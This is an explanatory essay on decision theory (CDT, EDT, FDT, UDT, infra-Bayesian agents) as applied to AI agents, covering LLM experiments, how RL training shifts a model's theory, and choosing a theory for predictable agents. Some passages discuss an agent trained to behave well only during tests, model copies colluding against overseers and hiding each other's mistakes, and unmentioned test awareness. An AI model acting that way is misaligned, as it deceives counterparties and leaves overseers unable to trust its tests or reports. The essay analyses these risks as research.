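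Changing the payoffs helps distinguish these interpretations. In one variant, each player got 3 extra points if the other cooperated, and in another, 7. Under the matching interpretation, the threshold for cooperating stays above 55% in both variants, but under the researchers' interpretation it falls to 20% or less. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%, which fits the researchers' interpretation much better. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten made little difference, as we would expect if the models were comparing expected values.

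The models' written reasoning mostly supports this account. The researchers had another language model search that reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own points was important throughout, and concern for the players' total was mostly absent. Arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, as in CDT.

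However, the control conditions suggest that some models were also responding to the mere mention of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The researchers also told five of the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which should reveal nothing about how the other agent reasons. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. (A perfect match between supposedly random sequences might reasonably make a player suspect some hidden connection.)

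Finally, the researchers calculated real scores by comparing five models' answers to existing benchmarks, then had the models play each other. With scores from a test of moral judgments, the average payoff was 1.73, so the models achieved nearly three quarters of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores from a very difficult exam, on which their answers differed far more, the average payoff was 1.02. The same models therefore cooperated or defected depending on which benchmark was used to calculate the scores.

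The experiment measures behavior only in a limited sense, because the points had no use outside the game. The researchers also chose mostly inexpensive models and set them to low reasoning effort where they could, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

### A test procedure

A developer could combine the strengths of these tests, starting with Newcomb's problem at several prizes and accuracies. With $1,000 in the open box, the accuracy above which EDT recommends one-boxing depends on the prize in the closed box:

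| Prize in the closed box | One-boxing is better above |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 50.05% |
| $10,000 | 55% |
| $2,000 | 75% |
| $1,001 | 99.95% |

A model that follows EDT should switch near these thresholds, while one that follows CDT should always take both boxes. A model that one-boxes in every case has probably learned the famous answer without the reasoning behind it. The prompt should include the Predictor's accuracy for each act and explain how the Predictor works, since FDT has the same thresholds only if the correlation comes entirely from the Predictor modeling the agent's reasoning.

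Newcomb's problem can't separate EDT from FDT when both recommend one box, but adding two other problems gives each theory a different pattern of answers:

| | Newcomb's problem, $1,000,000 prize | Parfit's hitchhiker, already in the city | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Keep the money | Refuse |
| EDT | One box | Keep the money | Pay |
| FDT | One box | Pay | Refuse |

A model's choice to pay the driver may reflect gratitude rather than a decision theory, and its refusal to pay the blackmailer may reflect disapproval of blackmail. Each problem therefore needs a version without the moral element. An automatic rescue service that nobody owns could replace the driver, and a program that gains nothing from the payment could send the letter instead of the blackmailer.

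The developer should ask each question many times, with the settings the model will have when deployed. If a model one-boxes in ten runs out of ten, its true rate could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 5% significance level. A hundred identical answers would raise that limit to 97%. The developer should also vary the wording and the order of the options. The test should be repeated after any further training, because *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that training can change a model's attitude to CDT.

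To compare what a model says with what it does, the tester needs a choice that affects something the model is working towards. Suppose a coding agent has a limited number of test runs for its program. It can take one extra run, and it will get a hundred more if an earlier copy, given exactly the same input, turned down the single run. The tester actually runs the earlier copy and gives out the test runs. In a separate conversation, the tester describes the same situation and asks the model what it would do. The experiments on self-prediction described earlier give little reason to expect its answer to match its choice.

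Tests should use a real Predictor because a model that has learned to distrust testers may not believe what it is told about the Predictor. The researchers who studied similarity gave models invented scores, and warn that publicizing such methods could make later tests less valid.

The model may also recognize the puzzle and answer from memory. To check for this, the tester can write a disguised version that keeps the payoffs and probabilities but leaves out the boxes, the Predictor and any mention of the literature, and compare the answers. If the model refuses to pay in XOR blackmail but pays in a disguised version about insurance letters, its first answer probably came from memory. The tester can also search the model's reasoning for the names of puzzles or guesses about the expected answer. Finding none doesn't prove that the model didn't recognize the puzzle, because Anthropic notes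 that models don't always mention it when they are aware of being tested.

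## How training shapes an agent's decision theory

A developer can end up with an agent that reasons like CDT or EDT without having chosen either theory. Training rewards some of a model's choices, and how the developer calculates the reward can let one kind of reasoning earn more reward than another.

### Scoring the outcome or scoring the act

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyzes agents that choose whichever act they expect an overseer (a person or a program) to score highest. He intends this as a model of *reinforcement learning*, in which training makes an agent more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward.

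Such a system can contain two decision theories. The agent uses one to work out which act will get the best score, and the overseer may use another to estimate how much good the act did. If a is the act, o is whatever the overseer observes of the result, and U is the utility of what happened, the score is

EDT overseer: E(U | a, o)

CDT overseer: E(U | do(a), o)

As before, do(a) means setting the act by hand.

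Suppose the Predictor in Newcomb's problem is 90% accurate, and the overseer counts the agent's money before giving a score. Both formulas then give a score equal to the amount of money, because the act adds nothing to what the overseer already knows. A CDT agent takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one, so the agent's decision theory determines how many boxes it takes.

Now suppose the money goes straight into an investment that the overseer can't see, so the overseer knows only which boxes the agent took. An EDT overseer scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. A CDT overseer scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing. The agent's act directly causes its score, so CDT and EDT agents both choose whichever option scores higher under the overseer's decision theory.

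Once the agent has taken both boxes, a CDT overseer agrees that the closed one was probably empty and that $101,000 is the best estimate of the agent's expected winnings. But if she uses such estimates as scores, she will teach the agent to one-box. To teach it to two-box, which she considers rational, she has to give scores she knows are inaccurate.

When two airlines ask the same model for pricing advice, the advice can depend on the model's reasoning or on a reviewer's, depending on how the model is rewarded in training. If the reward is the profit each airline made, the model's own reasoning determines whether it recommends undercutting. If a reviewer scores each proposed price before anyone posts it, it matters how the reviewer thinks a model should choose when a copy of it is advising the rival. A reviewer who expects the rival to receive the same advice will give a higher score to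 keeping prices up.

Oesterheld concludes that a developer who wants the overseer to settle such questions should have the overseer assign the score before it learns anything about the result. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow down learning. His proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and follows CDT or EDT. They don't explain how an agent that starts with no decision theory comes to act as if it follows one.

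### What a value learner can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies simpler agents. Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward from each act and updates it whenever it tries that act. It usually picks the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another to see what happens. The reward depends on both the act and the agent's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each act.

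In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds 5 and the closed box may hold 10. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the Predictor fills the closed box with probability p. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

average over the agent's choices: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The average is highest when p is 1, so the best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10. But whatever p is, taking both boxes earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the agent drifts towards two-boxing, like the exploring agent described earlier, and ends up earning 5.

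Bell and colleagues study agents that learn to estimate the value of each act accurately and eventually almost always pick the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent's policy settles, it must settle on a ratifiable one, meaning that every act the agent takes is the best available to an agent with that policy. If another act were better, the agent would eventually rate it higher and change its policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable.

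If an agent stops experimenting, the condition is weaker and requires only that all the acts it still takes are equally good. A learner that has always one-boxed can therefore keep one-boxing, provided it never finds out what happens when it takes both boxes.

A ratifiable policy can also be poor when neither action dominates the other. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent with the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because an agent that switched to A alone would get nothing. A learner can therefore get stuck choosing B and get half of what it would if both chose A.

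Some learners never settle on a policy. In a symmetrical version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that picks its top-rated city except for occasional experiments never divides its choices evenly, so it can't settle. In a variant where survival is worth 10 and dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Simulated agents that chose by the temperature formula described earlier for sampling tokens found this policy reliably if their temperature fell slowly enough.

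The same method seems to fail in a game of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent picks each move with the same probabilities as the agent, and a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. In simulations, the agents' preferences kept changing. Bell and colleagues couldn't prove that these agents never settle, but they proved it for another problem they designed for the proof.

In their practical example, a company has its self-driving cars drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, and careful driving probably does better because it causes fewer accidents. But if the company then makes its cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and start cutting in front of them, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test missed this because it measured the effects of individual acts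 of careful driving, not how other drivers respond to a policy of always driving carefully.

### Does repeated play teach one-boxing?

Some researchers expect any reinforcement learner to one-box after enough rounds of Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing earns more money. In an early experiment that supports this view, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen found that standard learning algorithms learned the choice with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma (*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016).

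This is compatible with the 2021 proof because the result depends on what the Predictor responds to. Take the usual prizes and three different Predictors:

| What the Predictor uses | What the agent experiences | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself, with 99% accuracy | $990,000 on average from one box, $11,000 from both | One box |
| The agent's choice in the previous round | One-boxing costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 next round | One box, if it values the next round enough |
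| The agent's probability of one-boxing | Both boxes always bring $1,000 more on average | Both boxes |

In the top row, the Predictor predicts the act itself, so the reward depends only on the act. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary learning problem. They consider the bottom row, where the Predictor predicts the agent's probabilities, more realistic for AI, because a program's probabilities are easier to predict than its random draws.

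In the middle row, the agent is building a reputation. If it can take its previous choice into account, it learns to one-box as long as it values a dollar in the next round at more than 0.001 of a dollar now. CDT also recommends one-boxing here, because the agent's choice in one round causes the prediction in the next. The agent has no such reason to one-box in a round it knows is the last, so this training doesn't necessarily prepare it for a Predictor it will meet only once.

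The result also depends on what the agent records rewards for. An agent could choose a whole policy, follow it for a hundred rounds and record the average reward. In the 2021 version of the problem, it would record 10 for always one-boxing and 5 for always two-boxing, and so learn to one-box. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier studies usually found that agents that assign values to policies learn the policy EDT would rate highest.

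Developers usually train language models by directly adjusting the probabilities of the models' answers, without a table of estimated values. Bell and colleagues left such methods to future work.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an August 2026 experiment that used one of these methods on the language model Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote 32 one-round prisoner's dilemmas with different stories. In one, two stallholders at a fair can keep their prices up or cut them. In another, both players write a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. Each prompt told Kimi that the other player was the same model reading the same text. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "Newcomb", but Kimi still reliably recognized the dilemma.

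The payoffs were the same as in the small twin dilemma used earlier, except that in some prompts a lone defector got 10 instead of 2. At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. Each answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15 answers to the same prompt. Training then made answers with grades above the group's average more likely and those with grades below it less likely.

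Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate and a lone defector gets 2. Each cooperator faces 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, while each defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors. Their grades are

cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −1/15

defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 16/15

The group's average is 1/2, so training reinforces defection and discourages cooperation. Yet if all 16 had cooperated, each would have received 1.

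The same thing happens with any other split. If k answers cooperate, a cooperator's grade is (2k − 17)/15 and a defector's is 2k/15, so a defector's grade is always 17/15 higher. The group's average grade is k/16, which falls towards zero as defection spreads. If all 16 answers agree, their grades are equal and that group has no effect on training. Training therefore leaves full cooperation unchanged only until one answer happens to defect and gets a grade of 2, while the cooperators get 13/15 each.

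Kimi's reasoning changed along with its choices. In a sample from the first training step, it reasoned that slashing its price was better whatever the other stallholder did, but that an identical model would make the same choice, so it kept its price up. After 70 steps, it again recognized that the other stallholder was the same model, but reasoned that its choice couldn't influence one made at the same time, so it slashed its price.

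The change spread to Kimi's stated views. When the researchers asked 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. They also asked it DTBench's 130 attitude questions. On 24 of these, its answer moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and on 2 it moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor.

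Kimi's new views depended on how the researchers asked about them. Before training, none of Kimi's answers described cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma as irrational, and after training 18 of 20 did. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, a forum where most people favor cooperating, recommends irrational behavior in this dilemma, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training.

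Learning to defect doesn't by itself show that a model has moved towards CDT. EDT also recommends defecting if the model already knows how often it cooperates, and it can do so even if the model is quite unsure. Suppose the model thinks every cooperation rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. It should then expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperates itself and 1/3 if it defects. Under EDT, cooperating is then worth 1/3 and defecting 2/3.

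The shift in stated views is therefore important evidence, but its cause is unclear. Kimi may have adopted causal reasoning, or it may have practiced arguments for defecting that are associated with the name "CDT" in its earlier training data. Training a second copy to cooperate on the same prompts would help separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of practicing the puzzles.

The researchers chose a very simple setting and a grading method that would make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models directly on twin dilemmas. More general multi-agent training might have a similar effect, and there could be far more of it, but the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and less consistent. The researchers have no good estimate of the size of this pressure, and they acknowledge that later training might easily override it. The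 most capable models don't currently show the same leaning towards CDT. When asked the same question about the correct theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and choice for agents whose models of the world are incomplete, including agents whose environment responds to their policy. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses, and the strongest guarantees about its performance assume that one of them is true. That assumption is hard to satisfy when the world contains the agent itself and Predictors as complex as the agent.

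An infra-Bayesian agent can instead keep a set of hypotheses without saying how probable each one is. It judges a policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst, then follows the policy with the best worst case:

choose π to maximize min_h E_h(reward | π)

Here π is a policy and h is a hypothesis in the set. The agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them, such as for a fair coin flip.

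It also learns from observations in an unusual way. When it rules out a course of events, it still counts what its policy would have earned there. Suppose its policy earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads. After seeing tails, the agent adds a fixed amount of 0.5 × 10 = 5 to its calculation. This keeps its later evaluations consistent with its original plan. UDT continues to count the heads branch in counterfactual mugging for a similar reason.

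Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. They tested it in May 2026 on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and a possible $10 in the closed one. The Predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing. If its accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's expected reward is therefore

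10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

The agent's average payoff increases with p, its probability of one-boxing, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and decreases with p when α is below 0.55. At 90% accuracy, for instance, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. In the simulations, the agent always one-boxed when α was above 0.55 and always two-boxed when it was below.

Aryal and colleagues' agent avoided the problem that value learners run into, but not by learning. They gave it the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy, which they acknowledge left it nothing to learn, and it compared a list of policies and picked the best. They say that it one-boxes for the correct reason, whereas EDT gets the right answer while misunderstanding the causal structure. This test can't show that, because EDT recommends the same choices at every level of Predictor accuracy, as would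 any method that compares whole policies using the same information.

The worst-case rule made a difference in another of their experiments, which had no Predictor. The agent repeatedly chose between two options. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the option with the higher probability of reward also carried a chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had assumed only 1% were risky had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right assumption did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it a median of about 40 short of the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right assumption.

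The agent handles only small problems, with a few possible outcomes and a single situation that repeats. Nobody can yet train a language model this way, and Aryal and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

### Training choices that push the other way

A small change in grading would have made training reinforce cooperation in Kimi instead of defection. If the researchers had graded each answer against an exact copy of itself, every cooperator would have received 1 and every defector 0. This grading would suit a model whose copies will run with the same input and random seed, but it could mislead a model whose copies will be sampled separately.

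The researchers could also have graded each answer on the two players' combined payoff. If 8 of 16 cooperate and a lone defector gets 2, a cooperator's grade would be (7 × 2 + 8 × 1) / 15 = 22/15 and a defector's (8 × 1 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 8/15. But the model might then learn to care about the other player while still reasoning causally. The agent Schwarz recommends is like this, and it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The Kimi experiment tested neither of these grading methods.

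Developers could also train a model to predict the reward that follows each act and have the system choose the act with the highest predicted reward. A comment on *language models can be utility maximising agents* suggests that this produces an EDT agent, much like the agent whose EDT overseer scores it from its act alone. Whether the system one-boxes would depend on the training data. Suppose half of the data comes from an agent that one-boxes 90% of the time and half from one that does so 10% of the time, and that the Predictor fills the closed box 90% of the time for the first agent and 10% for the second. In the combined data, the box is full for 82% of one-boxers and 18% of two-boxers, so the model predicts $820,000 for taking one box and $181,000 for taking both. If the model had data from only one of these agents, or knew which agent each record came from, it would predict $1,000 more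 for taking both.

A developer can also use an overseer that reasons evidentially and scores acts before seeing their results. Oesterheld proved that this works for idealized agents, but the proof doesn't establish how a language model would generalize from such scores to a new problem. Methods that compare whole policies have support from theory and from the small infra-Bayesian simulation. They require a lot of compute for a large model, because the developer has to evaluate many versions of the model and let the Predictor respond to each one.

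The Kimi researchers suggest testing *inoculation prompting* on models that have to train against other agents. In this method, the training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behavior so that the model is less likely to carry it over to other situations. The researchers also propose that one team build more realistic training that makes models favor CDT, while a second team tries to prevent this. Their own experiment tested only whether training makes models favor CDT.

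## Choosing a theory for an agent that others can predict

A developer who can shape an agent's decision theory has to choose which disposition to give the agent. Philosophers mostly debate which act is rational, and the two questions can have different answers. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes someone who gets a reward whenever he honestly believes the conclusion of a fallacious argument. He would benefit from being gullible in this way, even though the argument would still be fallacious.

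### How a two-boxer can build a one-boxer

Suppose a developer is convinced that CDT is correct. She must choose her agent's weights before a Predictor with 99% accuracy examines them, so her choice affects the prediction. An agent that one-boxes earns $990,000 on average, and one that two-boxes earns $11,000. Under CDT, she should therefore train a one-boxer. When the agent later gives up the extra $1,000, she can still call that act irrational, because by then nothing the agent did could change what was in the closed box.

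MacAskill generalizes this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He separates a *criterion of rightness*, the standard that makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, the method an agent uses to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players choose their moves by rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. His "Global CDT" applies the causal standard separately to acts, characters and rules. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can tell what sort of person one is.

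A defender of CDT can therefore agree with one-boxers about how to build an agent. But the developer can't list every problem her agent will meet, so she has to give it a general way of choosing. MacAskill expects the best procedure for an AI to be messy and to depend on its environment and computing power. That is plausible for everyday choices, where the theories agree, but such a procedure helps less with Predictors, because a capable agent may question its habit of one-boxing. If it concludes that CDT is correct and that the habit is merely useful, it might abandon the habit once the boxes are in front of it. A Predictor that foresaw this would leave the closed box empty.

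### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

The main argument for one-boxing is that it has a foreseeably better return, as Schwarz summarizes it in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on a book by Arif Ahmed. Two-boxers agree that one-boxers tend to end up richer, but they deny that this is because one-boxers choose better. In *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, who took both boxes, tells Erica, who took one, that Erica would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both, whatever the prediction was. On this view, a fair comparison would give both women boxes with the same contents, and the two-boxer would then do better. The two-boxer in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* adds that it isn't his fault if the Predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions.

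In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis likewise answered that two-boxers never had the option of taking a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He then asked whether one-boxers must at least admit that a good enough Predictor could make the followers of any theory poor. He concluded, with some regret, that they need not. A Predictor might try, for example, to do this to followers of EDT by filling the closed box only if she forecasts whichever choice EDT rejects.

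- If EDT rejected one-boxing, the million would be waiting for one-boxers, so EDT would recommend one-boxing.
- If EDT rejected two-boxing, the million would be waiting for two-boxers, so EDT would recommend two-boxing.
- If EDT rated the choices equally, the Predictor would never leave a million, so two-boxing would be better by $1,000.

Nobody can set up this problem, because every case of it contradicts itself. But a Predictor can easily reward the choice that CDT rejects, as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently say that ending up poorer doesn't prove them wrong, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that one-boxers' greater wealth doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

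Lewis's proof depends on the agent not seeing inside the closed box. When both boxes are transparent, EDT recommends taking both, and its followers usually don't get the million. A defender of FDT can then object to EDT on the grounds that its followers don't get rich.

The standoff matters less to a developer. Lewis's reply explains why a two-boxer isn't to blame for being poor, but the developer would prefer an agent that isn't poor, and she can often act before anyone fills the boxes. MacAskill makes a similar point about his child. If he didn't know what was in the boxes, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT, but if he knew and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT.

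### Which problems are fair?

To compare theories by how wealthy they make their agents, we have to decide which problems to count. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT matches or beats its rivals in *fair* problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand, not on how it decides.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely, and they give an example that shows why. Someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any agent that acts as the copy does. The FDT agent is always punished, while a CDT agent might escape, even though the punisher looks only at what agents do. It seems fairer to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent facing a copy of itself. But they know of no general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

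Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, challenges the idea of fairness with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are as usual, but the Predictor fills the closed box if she thinks the person would take both boxes in *Newcomb's original problem*. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game. Those who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000, and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. This is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition because the payoff depends on behavior in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the two problems, since both Predictors reward a disposition. A one-boxer could answer that the original Predictor at least responds to the choice the person is about to make.

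The developer doesn't need to settle what is fair, but she does need to know how often her agent will face each problem. Suppose both Predictors are perfect, and the agent meets the original problem n times and the Revenge r times. A disposition to one-box in the original is better if

999,000n > 1,000,000r

so the original has to be only about 0.1% more common. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that it is much more common, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, while hardly anyone rewards untrustworthiness. This seems right for an agent that does business. A supplier has an obvious reason to prefer buyers who will pay, and it is hard to think of one who would prefer buyers who won't.

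### What a CDT agent would change about itself

Developers may also want a theory to be stable, so that an agent following it has no reason to replace it. A CDT agent that expects to meet Predictors has a reason to rewrite itself, but it wouldn't turn itself into an FDT agent.

Suppose the agent can rewrite its code on Wednesday and will play Newcomb's problem on Friday against two Predictors, each 99% accurate. One copied the agent's code on Tuesday and has already made her forecast. The other will copy the code on Thursday. Let q be the probability that the Tuesday Predictor has filled her box. On Wednesday, CDT gives these values:

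| | Against the Tuesday Predictor | Against the Thursday Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Write code that one-boxes | 1,000,000q | $990,000 |
| Write code that two-boxes | 1,000,000q + 1,000 | $11,000 |

The agent will write code that one-boxes against the Thursday Predictor and two-boxes against the Tuesday one. If the Tuesday Predictor foresaw the rewrite, she left her box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000 from her. An FDT agent would one-box against both Predictors if they both model its reasoning. Similarly, the rewritten CDT agent would cooperate with copies made after Wednesday but defect against a copy made on Tuesday.

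Critics find it odd that the agent's behavior should depend permanently on when it rewrote itself. A causal decision theorist can reply that the date matters because the rewrite can influence only later forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, an FDT agent would never want to replace its theory in fair problems, though this claim is only as clear as their notion of fairness.

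With language models, the developer usually does the rewriting. Suppose a rival downloads a model's weights in March and the developer retrains the model in April. The retraining can't affect forecasts that the rival makes with the March version. But the developer may not know which version a Predictor has used. With the payoffs above, always one-boxing costs $1,000 against a Predictor with the old weights and gains $979,000 against one with the new weights, so it is the better policy if more than about one Predictor in a thousand has the new weights. If the closed box held a much smaller prize, this threshold would be higher and the dates would matter more.

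### Theories as advice about commitment

Some people who find FDT's advice absurd can accept it as advice about what to commit to. Schwarz calls the strongest kind of commitment *binding*, which turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. Before the prediction is made, even CDT recommends binding oneself to one-boxing. Schwarz thinks a person bound in this way then one-boxes without ever deciding to.

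She could also bind herself in advance for Newcomb's problems she doesn't yet expect, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends. More generally, she could commit to doing whatever it would have been best to have committed to. This gives much the same advice as FDT and UDT, but it doesn't imply that the rescued hitchhiker is rational to pay the driver once she has reached the city, only that she pays because she is the kind of person who keeps to the plan.

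Such a commitment can be worth money. In a blackmail case much like the extortionist's threats earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT agents would pay to bind themselves to refusing, while FDT agents refuse without having bound themselves. If the blackmailer targets a few refusers by mistake, those agents suffer the damage because, like the agent who takes the box with the bomb, they keep to a policy that was a good bet beforehand.

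But the idea of commitment doesn't determine how early the commitment should start. A commitment made today can't influence yesterday's forecast, so a CDT agent's commitment wouldn't cover that forecast, just as it didn't when the agent rewrote its code. A rule to do what one *would* have committed to earlier covers more cases, but it requires a prior that represents what one believed then. The idea also doesn't determine how one agent's commitments are linked to those of a similar agent, and EDT and FDT treat that link differently.

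In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski says that a UDT agent gets the most utility in the sense that its policy has the highest expected value under its own prior. MacAskill had objected to this standard with the example of someone who once thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He says she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that choosing whichever she turns out to like is also the best policy under her old beliefs. This answers the objection, but it doesn't tell a developer which prior to give the agent.

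### A supplier that tests its buyers

Suppose a company is building a purchasing agent, and a supplier offers to advance it goods worth 100 in return for a later payment of 60. No contract enforces the payment. Before shipping, the supplier runs a copy of the agent through a simulated purchase, and it ships only if the test predicts that the agent will pay. If the prediction is right with probability a, whether or not the agent would pay, the average gains are

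payer: a × (100 − 60) = 40a

non-payer: (1 − a) × 100

If the predictor is 90% accurate, an agent that pays averages 36 and one that doesn't averages 10. Paying is the better disposition if the accuracy is above 100/140, or about 71%.

Once the goods have arrived, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the 60, for the same reasons they recommend against paying the driver in the desert. At 90% accuracy, FDT and UDT recommend paying. The company can avoid the dispute by training the agent to pay before the supplier tests it. CDT supports this training because it affects the test result.

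A single accuracy figure can mislead the company. Suppose the test passes 95% of agents that would pay but also passes half of those that wouldn't. Payers then average 38 and non-payers average 50. Paying is the better disposition only if non-payers pass less than 40% as often as payers.

The supplier can also change the price. At a price p, paying is better for the buyer if

a > 100 / (200 − p)

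The threshold falls to about 56% at a price of 20 and rises to about 91% at a price of 90. A supplier with a weak test therefore has to charge a low price if it wants buyers to benefit from being honest.

An unscrupulous company might train its agent to pay in tests and keep the money in real purchases. If the supplier never noticed, this agent would gain 100 every time. But the company would be cheating the supplier, and it could no longer trust its own safety tests, because it would have built an agent that recognizes tests and behaves well only during them.

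Some arrangements can also make the choice of theory irrelevant. Paying has the better effects, so CDT recommends it, if an enforceable contract sets a penalty above 60 for not paying or if paying now brings future orders worth more than 60 to the buyer. These arrangements are often simpler than changing how an agent reasons, but they may cost too much for small purchases or be unavailable if no court or platform can enforce them.

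### Which theory would make advanced AI safer?

Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems following CDT would be easy to exploit. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a CDT agent pays for a box that is probably empty, and an agent that controlled large resources could lose them to someone who made many such offers. These researchers also worry that CDT agents would fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit everyone, and that developers might train models towards CDT without noticing. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld expect interactions between AI systems to become more common and to have higher stakes, and they propose a research program on the game theory of advanced agents, with a focus on cooperation. Even some people who are sympathetic to CDT as a theory of rational choice don't think we should build AI systems that always follow it.

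Other people worry about too much cooperation. If copies of a model treat their choices as linked, they may cooperate with each other at the expense of the people overseeing them. This would make the copies harder to oversee, especially if people rely on one copy to check another's work. On this view, a CDT agent's tendency to defect against copies of itself could be an advantage.

Both fears could be justified, because cooperation benefits those who cooperate and may harm everyone else. If two airlines' pricing agents cooperate by keeping fares high, passengers pay more. The harm also depends on the agents' goals. Copies that share the goal of keeping their overseers accurately informed gain nothing by hiding each other's mistakes. But a developer can't be sure what goals a model has, and oversight is most important when she is wrong about them.

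CDT isn't a reliable safeguard either. CDT agents can still cooperate if they interact repeatedly, and a CDT agent that could rewrite itself might choose to cooperate with its later copies. Replacing CDT also wouldn't make AI systems good at bargaining, since updateless agents can still get into commitment races. A developer who worries about oversight therefore has to test how copies behave when they are supposed to check each other, whichever theory they seem to follow.

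### How often will the choice matter?

Schwarz thinks situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise. Some people who work on AI safety consider decision theory far less urgent than preventing AI systems from seizing power. They add that a system capable enough to face exotic threats could probably correct its own decision theory before it faced them.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb-like problems are common in practice and will become more so with AI, partly because programmers may often act on forecasts of what their systems will do. Such problems can arise without a dedicated predictor. In one of their examples, ten agents can each spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten do. If they all follow CDT and know this about each other, each votes only if she already expects the other nine to. FDT agents vote because they recognize that the others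 reason the same way.

An AI system that starts out with CDT would also correct itself only partly. It would change how it acts towards Predictors who examine it after the correction, but it would still two-box against those who examined it before.

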